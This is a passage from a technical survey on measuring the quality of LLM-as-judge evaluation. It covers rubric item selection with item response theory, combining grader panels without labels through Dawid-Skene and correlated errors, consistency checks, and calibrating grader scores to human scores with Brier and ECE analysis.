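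An item gives the most information about a system that has an even chance of passing it. An item with a = 1.5 and b = 0 gives 0.56 units of information about a system at θ = 0, but only 0.02 about one at θ = 3, which almost always passes. The standard error of a capability estimate is 1 divided by the square root of the total information. Items whose results never vary are counted as giving no information.

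Finally, the method builds the rubric one item at a time. At each step, it adds the item that most increases the weighted average, across capability levels, of the logarithm of 1 plus the information collected so far. An item that gives 0.5 units at some level adds 0.41 there if the rubric has no information yet, but only 0.10 if it already has 4 units. The method therefore favours items that are informative at capability levels the rubric covers poorly. If the items are independent once capability is taken into account, the final weighted average is guaranteed to be at least 63% of the best possible value.

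The agreement filter raised kappa between the graders' majority verdicts and human labels from 0.604 to 0.743 on JudgmentBench, a legal benchmark. This is evidence of validity, because the human labels came from outside the method. But the two figures cover different items, and dropping the items that graders dispute would raise kappa even if those items were the most important ones. The paper doesn't report how many items remained. Agreement among graders also correlated only weakly with agreement with people on this benchmark (0.13). The graders remained more lenient than people, giving positive verdicts 56% to 63% of the time compared with 47%.

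On financial decision tasks, the item selection needed 49 items to reach its target, a correlation of 0.95 with the capability estimates from a separate half of the items. Random selection needed 131. The same graders had scored both halves, so any bias they shared would have affected both. The result therefore shows only that a short rubric can reproduce the results of a long one.

For five of the six datasets, a simpler model in which all items discriminate equally well scored better on two standard measures of fit. Most of the datasets had only 6 to 15 systems, too few to estimate each item's discrimination. The savings therefore probably came from choosing items of suitable difficulty. A team comparing two systems could not use this step.

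The paper's introduction describes a version anchored by a small human-labelled subset, but the version the researchers tested uses no human labels for calibration, only agreement among graders. They describe but did not test an extension that would weight each grader by its sensitivity and specificity.

### Scoring candidate items on six responses

Qian, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *From Structure to Validity*, also use graders' behaviour to choose items. For each query, three language models write two responses each, intended to be strong, medium and weak. Two other models grade all six against every candidate set of items. The program then picks the set with the highest value of

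0.25 × discrimination + 0.30 × agreement + 0.45 × stability − λ × redundancy

- Discrimination is the variance of the scores across the six responses, averaged over the graders.
- Agreement is 1 / (1 + the average variance between the graders' scores for the same response and item).
- Stability is 1 / (1 + the variance between the graders' discrimination values).
- Redundancy is the highest positive rank correlation between two items' scores, with a penalty λ of 0.05 or 0.10.

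The weights are misleading. Scores lie between 0 and 1, so stability can never fall much below 0.96 and has little influence on the choice despite its large weight. The choice depends mostly on discrimination and agreement. A single item that every response passes still scores 0.75, close to the maximum of a little above 0.8.

All four terms measure consistency or spread. Discrimination ignores direction, so an item gets the same score whether only the two weak responses pass it or only the two strong ones do. The responses were written to differ in quality, so checking that stronger ones score higher would require nothing extra.

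Qian and colleagues tested a simpler version of this objective on 750 pairs of responses with known human preferences. The items selected this way had higher discrimination and less disagreement between graders than directly generated items, but 17.8% of the selected revisions failed a check of whether they fit the task. Applying that check first necessarily reduced the figure to zero. Agreement with human preferences rose only from 48.1% for direct generation to 49.9% for the combined method. Guessing would give 50%, although the reported figures may count tied scores as errors.

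The full system did better on other benchmarks, and the check on meaning contributed more than the scores on the six responses. On RM-Bench Chat, accuracy was 64.3% with both, 58.1% without the scores and 50.4% without the check. These comparisons with human preferences test validity, but the objective does not.

### Testing rubrics against correct answers

Hasanbeig and colleagues build rubrics by comparing several attempts at the same task. In their example, a user asks for a column of totals in a spreadsheet. One attempt enters formulas, and another pastes in the same totals as fixed numbers, which won't update when the data change. Both would get full marks under a rubric that checks only the numbers, so comparing them shows that the rubric also needs to check for formulas.

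They tested the resulting rubrics on 259 spreadsheet tasks, each attempted by three language models. They checked the rubrics' grades against the benchmark's own program, which compares cells with a reference workbook. An output counted as wrong if fewer than 80% of its target cells matched. The same language model applied both rubrics in the comparison.

| Error | RubricCraft rubric | Rubric written from the task and source file |
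|---|---|---|
| False pass: grader gives a wrong output at least 3.5 out of 4 (312 outputs) | 29.5% | 42.6% |
| False fail: grader gives an output that the program accepts less than 3 out of 4 (190 outputs) | 0% | 2.6% |

These are tests of validity because the program's verdicts don't depend on any language model's judgments. Even the better rubric accepted almost 30% of the wrong outputs.

However, the comparison was uneven because RubricCraft's rubric writer saw how the reference workbook differed from the original file, while the model that wrote the other rubric did not. RubricCraft's advantage may come largely from seeing the answers. Repairing rubrics after a single attempt barely changed the false-pass rate on one model's outputs, which was 32.7% with the unrepaired drafts and 32.1% with the repaired rubrics.

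The criterion also has faults. AI agents audited 19 repairs prompted by disagreements among the three models' attempts, and judged the reference workbook wrong in 11 of those tasks. Some of the "false passes" may therefore be correct.

### Planting flaws in the rubric itself

Aich, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment*, apply the idea of planted errors to rubrics. They made 720 damaged versions of 60 rubrics written by experts, for example by deleting, duplicating or merging items or making them vague. They then checked which of 17 measures of rubric quality changed.

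One measure is the content validity ratio, which psychologists use to summarise whether experts consider an item essential:

ratio = (number of experts who call the item essential − half the panel) / half the panel

If four of five experts call an item essential, the ratio is (4 − 2.5) / 2.5 = 0.6. In this study, GPT-5.5 took the role of all five experts. The average ratio fell sharply when the researchers made items easy to satisfy without doing good work. But merging several items into one raised average relevance, because a broad item relates to more of the task. A program that optimises average relevance would therefore tend to produce broad, vague rubrics, so a team should also check the number of items.

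A simple classifier used the changes in the 17 measures to identify which of eight flaws the researchers had planted, and it was right 75.0% of the time. Claude Opus 4.8, asked to name the flaw directly, was right 56.7% of the time and recognised only 18% of the undamaged rubrics as sound. The classifier had a large advantage because it compared each damaged rubric with its clean original. Claude saw only the rubric and the task, as a team with a newly generated rubric would.

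This experiment is evidence that the measures detect known damage. It can't show that a rubric that scores well on them leads to correct grades, because nobody compared the grades with human labels.

Shifting points from important items to unimportant ones left 16 of the 17 measures unchanged, because only one took the items' weights into account. Separate measures of weighting did change. On these measures, 10 of the 48 expert rubrics they could assess also appeared to give more points to less essential items. Some of those ten may be false alarms, because a correlation over a handful of items can be negative by chance, and the experts who set the weights may have understood the task better than the simulated panel.

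## Using several graders when labels are missing

Five simulated experts that all run on one model will probably share that model's mistakes. Many teams instead combine graders built on different models, hoping that one will catch what another misses. Such a panel can produce verdicts without any human labels, but agreement among its members is good evidence that a verdict is correct only if they rarely make the same mistakes.

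### What agreement can show

When two graders give opposite verdicts on an output that has one correct label, one of them must be wrong. On the 60 answers in the running example, grader A failed 13 and grader B failed one, so they disagreed on at least 12 and made at least 12 errors between them. The labels show that they made 18 errors, 11 of them by grader B, but the verdicts alone could not have shown which grader was worse.

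Agreement among graders does not guarantee that their verdicts are correct. *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (2025) works out every set of error rates that is logically compatible with a panel's verdicts, whether the errors are independent or shared. *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (Chen, Rambachan and Tamer, 2026) proves that without assumptions about how the graders' errors are related, the true pass rate could be anything from 0% to 100%, however many models vote. For example, the graders might react only to style and vote the same way on good and bad outputs, in which case any pass rate would produce the same votes.

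Outside knowledge of the error rates narrows the range. If a grader passes a share w of the outputs, and its sensitivity is at least a and its specificity at least b, then

(w + b − 1) / b ≤ true pass rate ≤ w / a

Grader A passed 78% of the 2,000 answers. If its sensitivity is at least 0.80 and its specificity at least 0.43, the lower ends of the intervals from the 60 labels, the true pass rate is between 49% and 97.5%. The 60 labels alone give a narrower interval, 68% to 89%, so these bounds are mainly useful when the limits on the error rates come from a larger labelled set. Chen and colleagues also advise keeping each model's verdicts instead of only counting votes. In their example with three models labelling toxic text, keeping the verdicts roughly halved the width of the range.

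### The Dawid-Skene model

Most methods for combining graders without labels make stronger assumptions. The best known is a latent-class model from a 1979 paper by the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene. It treats each output's true label as a hidden class. The other unknowns are the share of outputs in each class and an error table for each grader, which gives the probability of each verdict for each true label. When verdicts are pass or fail, the grader's sensitivity and specificity determine the table.

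The usual way to fit the model alternates between the labels and the error tables:

1. Take the majority vote on each output as its provisional label.
2. Treat these labels as correct, and calculate the pass rate and each grader's error table.
3. Use the pass rate and error tables to calculate the probability that each output is good.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers settle, counting each output as partly good and partly bad according to its probability.

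Step 3 uses Bayes' rule:

P(good | verdicts) = pG / (pG + (1 − p)B)

Here p is the estimated pass rate, G is the chance that a good output would get these verdicts, and B is the chance that a bad one would. Suppose p is 0.80 and three graders each have a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.90. If two pass an output and one fails it, G is 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.045 and B is 0.10 × 0.10 × 0.90 = 0.009. The probability that the output is good is then 95%.

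Multiplying the chances together is correct only if the graders err independently given the true label, which *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) states as an assumption of the model. If one grader passes a bad answer, that must not change the chance that another will pass it too. The model also assumes that each grader's error rates are the same for every output in a class, so it doesn't account for bad answers that are unusually hard to spot.

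The model needs at least three graders. Two graders with pass-or-fail verdicts produce four vote patterns, whose shares add up to 1, so the team observes three independent numbers but has to estimate five. With three graders, it observes seven and estimates seven. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) used only two language models as graders, but set the model's starting values with 400 human labels.

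Longer scales need larger tables, with 25 cells per grader on a five-point scale. *AGORA* (Ahn, 2026) replaces each table with five parameters from item response theory, one for how sharply a grader's scores rise with quality and four for the thresholds between scores. With five graders and all 1,600 SummEval summaries, the correlation with human scores was 0.556 for Ahn's method and 0.555 for Dawid-Skene. With only 50 summaries, Dawid-Skene dropped to 0.529, hardly better than a plain average of the graders (0.526), while Ahn's method stayed at 0.550. Neither method uses labels, so a team can usually avoid this shortage by fitting either one to all 2,000 answers instead of the 60 labelled ones.

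The votes also can't show which hidden class is the good one. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* decides this by majority vote, which fails if most graders are wrong more often than right. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) simulated repeated verdicts from one such grader, with a J of −0.30. Without labels, a latent-class model ranked a random positive item above a random negative one 27% of the time, and adding labelled items raised this to 72%. For estimating the share of positives, however, using the labels alone was nearly as accurate as using the labels and verdicts together.

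### Three graders with the same blind spot

In this invented example, 1,600 of the 2,000 answers are good, 300 omit a deadline and 100 have some other fault. Three graders never detect a missing deadline, so they grade those answers exactly as they grade good ones. Otherwise their errors are independent.

| Answers | Number | Chance that each grader passes one | Expected number passed by all three |
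|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 1,600 | 95% | 1,372 |
| Missing deadline | 300 | 95% | 257 |
| Other fault | 100 | 10% | 0 |

Any two of these graders agree on 90% of the answers. The Dawid-Skene model splits the answers into 1,900 that the graders usually pass and 100 that they usually fail, and treats the first group as the good answers.

| | Model's estimate | Truth |
|---|---|---|
| Pass rate | 95% | 80% |
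| Sensitivity of each grader | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Specificity of each grader | 0.90 | 0.26 |
| Chance that an answer passed by all three is good | over 99.9% | 84% |

More answers would not correct these estimates, because the model already fits the votes perfectly. Adding a better grader would not correct them either. Suppose a fourth grader passes 95% of good answers and catches 90% of bad ones, including those with missing deadlines. The model would count most of its correct warnings about deadlines as false alarms and put its sensitivity at 0.82, so the only useful grader would look like the worst of the four.

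A few labels can reveal the problem. If a random sample of 60 contained 12 bad answers, each of the three original graders would catch about 3 of them. A grader with a specificity of 0.90 would catch so few less than once in a million samples. The team could also label 20 random answers that all three graders passed. There is a 97% chance that at least one would be bad, whereas the model predicts practically none.

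To fix the problem, the team can treat the panel's combined verdict as that of a single grader and measure its sensitivity and specificity on the labelled sample. Adding the labels to the Dawid-Skene fit is less reliable, because the 1,940 unlabelled answers still pull the estimates towards the solution in which errors are independent. By reading the bad answers that the panel passed, the team would also see what they have in common and could then add a rubric item about deadlines.

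Medical researchers face the same problem when they compare diagnostic tests without a definitive test to check them against. *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models* explains that tests often fail together because they measure the same biomarker or because mild cases are hard for all of them. In the simulations of *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models*, ignoring this dependence gave biased estimates and unreliable intervals, but it was much better than treating one imperfect test as perfect.

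Some models allow for dependence. *Latent Class Log‐Linear Models for Estimating Diagnostic Test Accuracy* (Okkaoglu, Welton and colleagues, 2026) evaluates one that adds terms for pairs of tests that err together. Choosing among such models is difficult. According to *Latent Class Analysis*, a paper on tests for the parasitic disease schistosomiasis, data from ten or fewer tests can rarely distinguish between two common forms of dependence, even though the two give substantially different estimates of sensitivity and specificity. The paper suggests applying a definitive test to some patients, which is the medical equivalent of labelling a sample of outputs.

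### How often language models make the same mistakes

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine language models from seven model families decide whether one sentence implied another, contradicted it or did neither. The 1,000 sentence pairs came from a public dataset, MNLI, with 100 human labels per pair. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39. A formula from survey statistics converts this into a number of independent votes:

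effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Here k is the number of graders and r is the average correlation between their errors. Nine graders with an r of 0.39 are worth about 2.2 independent ones, and adding more graders with the same correlation could not raise this above 1/0.39, or about 2.6. All nine graders agreed on 319 pairs and were wrong on 9.1% of them.

Majority voting was right on 72.0% of the pairs, the best single model on 71.8%, and Dawid-Skene on 70.7%, though Dawid-Skene slightly beat majority voting on another of the four datasets. Kohli deliberately included many pairs that people disagree on, so some of the shared "errors" may be defensible readings. But even on the 179 pairs where at least 80% of people agreed, the panel was worth only 2.7 votes.

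Newer and more accurate models don't seem to err more independently. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) compared graders on pairs of answers with known preferences. Ten graders, made from five small open models with two prompts each, had an error correlation of 0.21 and were equivalent to 3.5 independent votes. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right on 91% to 93% of 400 pairs from RewardBench, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three together were equivalent to 1.4 independent votes. Errors were about as correlated between graders from different companies as between graders from the same company.

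Wrong labels may explain part of that 0.56. If two graders each err on 5% of outputs, independently of each other, and 3% of the labels are wrong, both graders will seem wrong on most of the mislabelled outputs. Each will appear 92% accurate, and their apparent errors will correlate at 0.33. Hossain and colleagues report that randomly flipping up to 10% of the labels hardly changed the correlation among the small open models. But those models were wrong on more than a third of the pairs, and label errors matter more for graders that make few mistakes of their own.

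*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* also found that language models and a different kind of automated grader made correlated errors and agreed more with one another than with the labels. This may be because the graders shared training, or because the raters followed conventions that nobody had written into the rubric, an omission the team could correct.

Shared errors also distort comparisons between systems. A grader tends to mark a system's wrong answer correct when it would have given the same answer itself. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), graders therefore overstated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, especially models from the same company or family.

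### Fourteen graders of programming feedback

The programming study, *Beyond Consensus*, also tests how well voting works when nearly all the graders are too lenient. Most of its 14 graders caught under 25% of the invalid comments. Jain and colleagues had all 14 models write feedback on the 366 faulty programs and then grade one another's comments and their own. People had labelled six models' comments, so the researchers could compare the true share of valid comments for each of the six with the share a grader or panel reported. The table gives the largest error for each method.

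| Method | Human labels used | Largest error, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Worst single grader | None | 17.6 |
| Majority vote | None | 14.8 |
| Majority vote after repairing missing verdicts | None | 4.8 |
| Veto by 4 of 14 graders, after repair | To choose the number 4 | 2.8 |
| Regression without labels | None | 15.8 |
| Regression with five labelled sets | About 5,000 comments | 1.2 |

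Majority voting did badly at first because a comment needed eight "valid" votes, so the 9.7% of verdicts that were missing counted against the comments. The researchers matched misquoted comments to the originals and standardised the labels, which cut the missing verdicts to 3.5%. Even then, majority voting caught only 19.2% of the invalid comments.

The minority veto rejects a comment if at least four of the 14 graders call it invalid. This suits lenient graders, whose rare objections carry more information than their approval, and missing verdicts hardly affect it. It passed 95.5% of the valid comments and caught 30.9% of the invalid ones. The estimated shares were close to the truth because the valid comments it rejected roughly offset the invalid ones it accepted. If used to filter individual comments, it would still let through more than two-thirds of the invalid ones. The threshold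 of four also came from the labelled data, and the paper's appendix gives a larger error, 4.4 points, in a held-out test. No voting rule could have caught every invalid comment, since all 14 graders missed the same 26% of them (29% according to a figure caption).

The regression applies the measured-rate formula, used earlier to compare graders A and B, to every combination of system and grader. With 14 systems and 14 graders, this gives 196 observed shares from which to estimate 42 unknowns: a valid share for each system and two error rates for each grader. Without labels, the fit tended to underestimate the graders' leniency and so overestimate the valid shares. The researchers therefore added a penalty for estimates that differed from the valid shares and error rates measured on labelled sets, weighting specificity ten times as heavily as sensitivity. One labelled set made the regression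 as accurate as the best voting rule, and further sets improved it.

The final figure of 1.2 points is less impressive than it looks. It is an average over six tests, each on a single held-out set, whereas each voting rule's figure is its largest error across several sets. Five of the six models also had similar valid shares, between 92.8% and 95.4%. Guessing each set's valid share from the average of the other five, without any grader, would have been wrong by only 2.3 points on average. However, the appendix reports that with four or more labelled sets, even the least favourable choice of sets gave a smaller error than the best voting rule.

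Each labelled set contained between 873 and 1,230 comments, so the results don't show how the regression would perform with 60 labels. A team with that few labels can still use the same idea on a smaller scale by measuring one grader's error rates and correcting for them.

### Consistency checks that need no labels

A team can also test each grader for contradictions. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, took 650 questions with six answers each and had graders compare every pair of answers in both orders. That makes 30 verdicts per question, from which they calculated two measures:

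- Intra-pair instability is the share of the 15 pairs on which the verdict changes when the answers swap places.
- Weak total order violation is the smallest number of verdicts that would have to change to produce a consistent ranking, with ties allowed.

If a grader prefers A to B, B to C and C to A in both presentation orders, its instability is 0, but at least two of its six verdicts have to change to make them consistent. Contradictory verdicts can't all be correct, so the minimum number of changes is also a minimum for the number of errors.

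Across 13 language models, both measures correlated well with error rates measured against labels. The rank correlations were 0.80 for instability and 0.79 for order violations on LLMBar, a benchmark with deliberately misleading answers, and 0.89 and 0.88 on RewardBench 2. With 13 models, a correlation of 0.80 has a 95% interval from roughly 0.45 to 0.94. The models also ranged from Llama 3.1 8B to Gemini 2.5 Pro, and general ability probably improves both consistency and accuracy. A correlation across such a wide range is weak evidence that consistency can guide the harder choice between two strong graders.

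Low scores on these measures don't prove that a grader is accurate. A grader that always prefers the longer answer, or calls every pair a tie, would score a perfect 0 on both. The measures are more useful for ruling graders out. Even the best grader, Gemini 2.5 Pro, was unstable on 25% of pairs when all six answers came from the same model and differed little in quality, compared with 7% when the answers came from six different models. Having a grader write one rubric per question and reuse it for every pair reduced instability by 16%.

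Feng and colleagues also argue that people are too inconsistent to serve as a gold standard, because human verdicts had an instability of 33% on the similar answers. But they gave the two orders of each pair to different people, so this figure, unlike the graders' figures, includes ordinary disagreement between raters.

### When another grader adds information

An extra grader is useful if it catches failures that the others miss without raising too many false alarms. Independent errors alone don't make it useful, because adding a coin-tossing grader to the three frontier models would raise their effective votes from 1.4 to 2.2 without adding any information.

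Hossain and colleagues made their panel of graders more independent by mixing strong and weak models, because errors correlated at only 0.07 between the two groups. Adding five small open models to six frontier models doubled the effective number of votes on RewardBench, from 1.9 to 3.8, and raised majority-vote accuracy from 90.0% to 91.5%. However, GPT, Claude and Grok reached 93.3% on their own. On a second dataset, where the frontier models were less accurate, the mixed panel was the most accurate one tested, at 71.3%.

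Giving graders different evidence may help more than using graders from different companies. For example, one grader could receive the source document while another runs the code. Three graders that see only the answer cannot detect that it omits a deadline unless they already have information about that deadline.

A team can use the labelled sample to check whether adding a new grader helps. Grader A missed 3 of the 12 bad answers. Suppose that a new grader catches 2 of those 3, and that failing every answer that either grader fails also fails two more good answers (invented data). Specificity rises from 9/12 to 11/12, sensitivity falls from 44/48 to 42/48, and J rises from 0.67 to 0.79. This is promising, but the gain comes from catching just two more bad answers, and a team that tried many combinations would probably find one that looked this good by luck.

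Adding graders also doesn't make the sample of outputs larger. Hossain and colleagues repeatedly drew 100 pairs of answers and tested whether ten graders significantly preferred one side. In 28% of the draws for one category, the preference was significant only if they counted all 1,000 votes as independent observations. The test should count each pair once, however many graders voted on it.

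## Calibrating the grader's scores to human scores

Calibration fits a rule that turns a score from one grader or a panel into an expected human score or a probability of passing. It can correct leniency, harshness and a badly used scale, but it doesn't change the grader's own scores, so it can't add anything the grader missed.

### Shifts, lines, curves and steps

In this invented example, people and a grader each scored eight answers from 1 to 10.

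| Answer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grader | 6 | 7 | 7 | 8 | 8 | 9 | 9 | 10 |
| Human | 3 | 5 | 7 | 4 | 5 | 7 | 8 | 9 |

The grader's mean is 8 and the human mean is 6, so the simplest rule is a shift that subtracts 2 from every score. A linear fit also adjusts the spread. Its slope is the sum of the products of the two scores' deviations from their means, divided by the sum of the grader's squared deviations:

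slope = 15 / 12 = 1.25

expected human score = 6 + 1.25 × (grader score − 8)

An isotonic fit is a series of steps, and it assumes only that the expected human score never falls as the grader score rises. It starts from the average human scores for each grader score, which are 3, 6, 4.5, 7.5 and 9. The average falls from 6 to 4.5 between grader scores 7 and 8, so the fit pools the four answers with those grader scores and predicts a human score of 5.25 for both.

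| Rule | Grader scores 6, 7, 8, 9, 10 become | Mean error, same answers | Mean error, omitted answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6, 7, 8, 9, 10 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Shift | 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 | 1.00 | 1.14 |
| Linear | 3.5, 4.75, 6, 7.25, 8.5 | 0.94 | 1.21 |
| Isotonic | 3, 5.25, 5.25, 7.5, 9 | 0.56 | 1.30 |

Errors are absolute values. For the last column, each rule was refitted eight times, each time on seven answers, and used to predict the one left out. Of the three fitted rules, the isotonic fit has the smallest error on the answers used to fit it and the largest on the omitted answers. Eight answers are too few to support its four separate levels.

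When the labels are pass or fail, a logistic fit gives a probability:

P(pass) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a + b × score)))

With a = −16 and b = 2, for example, an answer that scores 8 has a 50% chance of passing and one that scores 9 has an 88% chance. Many papers call this method Platt scaling. If every labelled pass scores higher than every labelled failure, the best-fitting b is infinite and the predicted probabilities are close to 0 or 1. This often happens by chance in small samples, so the fit should include a penalty on large values of b.

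Bayesian shrinkage is a more general protection against luck. It pulls an estimate from a few labels towards a value that is plausible in advance, such as the average over similar rubric items. For a shift, the weight on an item's own labels is

weight = n / (n + noise variance / variance between items)

Suppose people score one rubric item 1.0 point below the grader on average, but only five answers have labels for it. On other items the average difference is 0.4 points. If the noise variance is nine times the variance between items, the weight on this item's own difference is 5/(5 + 9) = 0.36, and the estimated difference is 0.4 + 0.36 × 0.6 = 0.61 points. With 60 labels, the weight would be 0.87 and the estimate 0.92 points.

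Shrinkage also works for probabilities. In the running example, grader B failed only one of the 60 answers, and that answer was bad. Without shrinkage, every answer that grader B fails would get a 0% chance of being good. Adding five imaginary labels with the overall pass rate of 80% raises this to (0 + 4) / (1 + 5) = 67%, which is a fairer estimate from one observation.

### How many labels each fit can bear

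A constant shift takes the fewest labels to estimate. If the difference between human and grader scores has a standard deviation of one point, 60 labels are enough to estimate the shift to within about 0.25 points, and ten are enough to estimate it to within about 0.6. A slope is harder to estimate. When the grader's scores have the same spread as the human scores and correlate with them at 0.50, the slope is 0.50, and its 95% interval with 60 labels runs from about 0.27 to 0.73.

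The reliability of a logistic fit depends mainly on the number of outputs in the rarer class. A rule of thumb from medical statistics is that each fitted slope needs about ten such outputs, so 12 failures are enough for only one slope. The reliability of an isotonic fit depends on the number of labels per step. If 60 labels were spread evenly over five scores, each score would have only 12, the same number that left grader A's specificity so uncertain. Several hundred labels are a more sensible minimum, although no experiment seems to have established one.

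In *Two Ways to De-Bias an LLM-as-a-Judge*, Morandi (2026) compared a Bayesian linear fit with a small neural network that can learn a curve. The data were 1,700 model-written answers that GPT-4 had scored from 1 to 5. Morandi used those scores in place of human ones and simulated a grader by lowering them, distorting the scale nonlinearly and adding noise. The table gives the mean error on 200 held-out answers.

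| Correction | 100 labels | 1,500 labels |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.738 | 0.738 |
| Bayesian linear fit | 0.356 | 0.359 |
| Neural network | 0.340 | 0.320 |

The linear fit had stopped improving by 100 labels, and Morandi estimates that it settles after 30 to 50. The network kept improving because the simulated bias included a curve that no straight line can match. Morandi writes in one passage that the linear fit had the lower error at 100 labels, but in the results the network's error was lower. The gap of 0.016 is too small to favor either method, because Morandi ran the network only once and the linear fit's error had a standard deviation of 0.023 over 50 repetitions with new random data.

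The simulated grader was also unusually good, correlating at about 0.89 with the reference scores. Weak graders need more labels. In *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues (2026) linearly rescaled graders' scores for health advice in three Indian languages. With fewer than about 40 labelled answers, the 95% interval for the correlation with human scores on held-out answers included zero. When the true slope is close to zero, a small sample can easily produce a negative estimate, which reverses the grader's ranking.

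*Quantiles, Not Points* (Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen, 2026) compared 17 calibration methods on real human ratings. It used four language models as graders, including GPT-5 and Kimi K3, on five datasets with five-point scales, and held out 30% of the data for testing.

| Method | Median held-out error |
|---|---|
| No calibration | about 0.77 |
| Logistic fit | 0.62 |
| Isotonic fit | 0.57 |
| Linear fit | 0.55 |
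| Neural network | 0.55 |
| Quantile matching | 0.53 |

Using the whole calibration set instead of a tenth of it reduced the error by only 4.3% for methods fitted to all their labels at once. Judging by the dataset sizes, a tenth was roughly 60 to 170 labels. This is good evidence that a team with about 60 labels can get most of the benefit of calibration from a simple fit.

The ranking of methods is less certain. Methods that updated after each label or batch, including the linear fit, the neural network and quantile matching, appear to have been scored at their best point on the held-out data. A team has to decide when to stop without seeing that data. Stopping after 200 labels made the median error 5% to 6% higher than at the best point, and stopping after 100 made it about 9% higher. Differences of 0.02 to 0.04 between methods are no larger than the advantage of being scored at the best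 point.

Quantile matching, which Subasic and colleagues proposed for graders, also has a different aim from the other fits. It replaces each grader score with the human score at the same percentile, which reproduces the spread of human scores but ignores which human score belongs to which output. If a grader's scores have a correlation of 0.30 with human scores, an output one standard deviation above the grader's mean has an expected human score 0.30 standard deviations above the human mean, but quantile matching puts it one standard deviation above. If the grader's scores were unrelated to quality, quantile matching would give twice the mean squared error of predicting the human mean for every output.

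Subasic and colleagues also found that calibration narrowed the gap in error between smaller and larger models, by 84% for GPT-OSS-20b and GPT-5. But replacing both models' scores with the same constant would close the gap completely. None of the 17 methods predicted a constant, so we can't tell how much of the improvement a constant would also have produced.

With 60 labels, a shift or a shrunken linear fit is the sensible choice. For panels of graders, *A Finite-Calibration Regime Map for LLM Judge Panels* (2026) similarly reports that simple ways of combining graders often capture most of the useful signal, while a table with an entry for every combination of verdicts needs enough labels to fill each entry.

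### Perfect calibration without information

A program that gives every answer in the running example a score of 0.80 is perfectly calibrated, because 80% of the answers are good. It is also useless for telling good answers from bad ones. The Brier score exposes this. It is the mean squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, which is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, so lower is better. The constant program scores

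0.80 × (0.80 − 1)² + 0.20 × (0.80 − 0)² = 0.032 + 0.128 = 0.16

Grader A gives pass/fail verdicts, so the team first replaces each verdict with the share of good answers among those that received it. Of the 47 answers that grader A passed, 44 were good, so a pass becomes 0.936. Of the 13 it failed, 4 were good, so a fail becomes 0.308. These probabilities are also perfectly calibrated on the 60 answers, but their Brier score is 0.093.

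The difference comes from a decomposition that *More on verification of probability forecasts for football outcomes* (2021) attributes to the meteorologist Allan Murphy. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) derives it step by step. Group the outputs by predicted probability. In group k, let p be the prediction, q the actual pass rate and w the group's share of all outputs. A share q of the group has outcome 1 and the rest has outcome 0, so the group's mean squared error is

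q(p − 1)² + (1 − q)p² = p² − 2pq + q = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The first term is the group's calibration error. The second remains even if the prediction is exactly right, because the group contains both good and bad outputs. Let ȳ be the overall pass rate, which is the weighted average of the q's. The weighted average of the second term is then

Σ w q(1 − q) = ȳ − Σ w q² = ȳ(1 − ȳ) − Σ w(q − ȳ)²

Putting the two together gives

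Brier score = Σ w(p − q)² − Σ w(q − ȳ)² + ȳ(1 − ȳ)

The three parts are calibration error, resolution and base-rate uncertainty. Base-rate uncertainty depends only on the share of good outputs, so it is the same for every grader of the same outputs. Resolution measures how much pass rates differ between the groups. It is the part that lowers the score, and a collapsed grader lacks it.

| Predictions | Calibration error | Resolution | Base-rate uncertainty | Brier score |
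|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 for every answer | 0 | 0 | 0.160 | 0.160 |
| Grader A, verdicts as 1 and 0 | 0.024 | 0.067 | 0.160 | 0.117 |
| Grader A, recalibrated | 0 | 0.067 | 0.160 | 0.093 |
| Grader B, verdicts as 1 and 0 | 0.034 | 0.011 | 0.160 | 0.183 |
| Grader B, recalibrated | 0 | 0.011 | 0.160 | 0.149 |

Calibration brings the first column to zero and leaves the second unchanged. Grader B scores worse than the constant program before calibration and slightly better afterwards, but its resolution is only 7% of the base-rate uncertainty, compared with 42% for grader A. For pass-or-fail verdicts, resolution is zero exactly when Youden's J is zero.

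The recalibrated Brier scores are somewhat too low because the pass rates were estimated and tested on the same 60 labels. When each answer's prediction is based on the other 59 labels, grader A's score rises to 0.103 and the constant program's to 0.165, so grader A is still clearly better.

Small samples also exaggerate resolution when there are many score levels. An uninformative grader that spread 60 answers over ten scores would show an average resolution of about 0.024 by chance, more than twice grader B's. *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (Siegert, 2013) discusses estimates that correct for this kind of bias but have more variance. With 60 labels, it's better to compare two or three broad score groups than ten separate scores.

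### Expected calibration error in small samples

Papers often summarise calibration with expected calibration error (ECE). The usual method sorts outputs into bins by predicted probability, takes the gap between the average prediction and the pass rate in each bin, and averages the gaps:

ECE = Σ (outputs in bin / all outputs) × |average prediction − pass rate|

Gaps in opposite directions can't cancel between bins, so chance differences between predictions and pass rates add up. If a team sorts 60 outputs into ten bins of six, and the prediction is a perfectly calibrated 0.80 for every output, the pass rate in a bin can never be exactly 0.80. Five passes give 0.83, a gap of 0.03, while six give a gap of 0.20 and four a gap of 0.13. Weighting every possible count by its probability gives an average gap of 0.13, so perfectly calibrated predictions appear to be off by an average of 13 percentage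 points.

Putting all 60 labels in one bin would reduce the expected gap to about 0.04. Reducing it to 0.01 with ten bins would take about 10,000 labels. *V-ECE* (2026) explains that the gap arises because the calculation measures distance from noisy pass rates on the same data that produced those rates.

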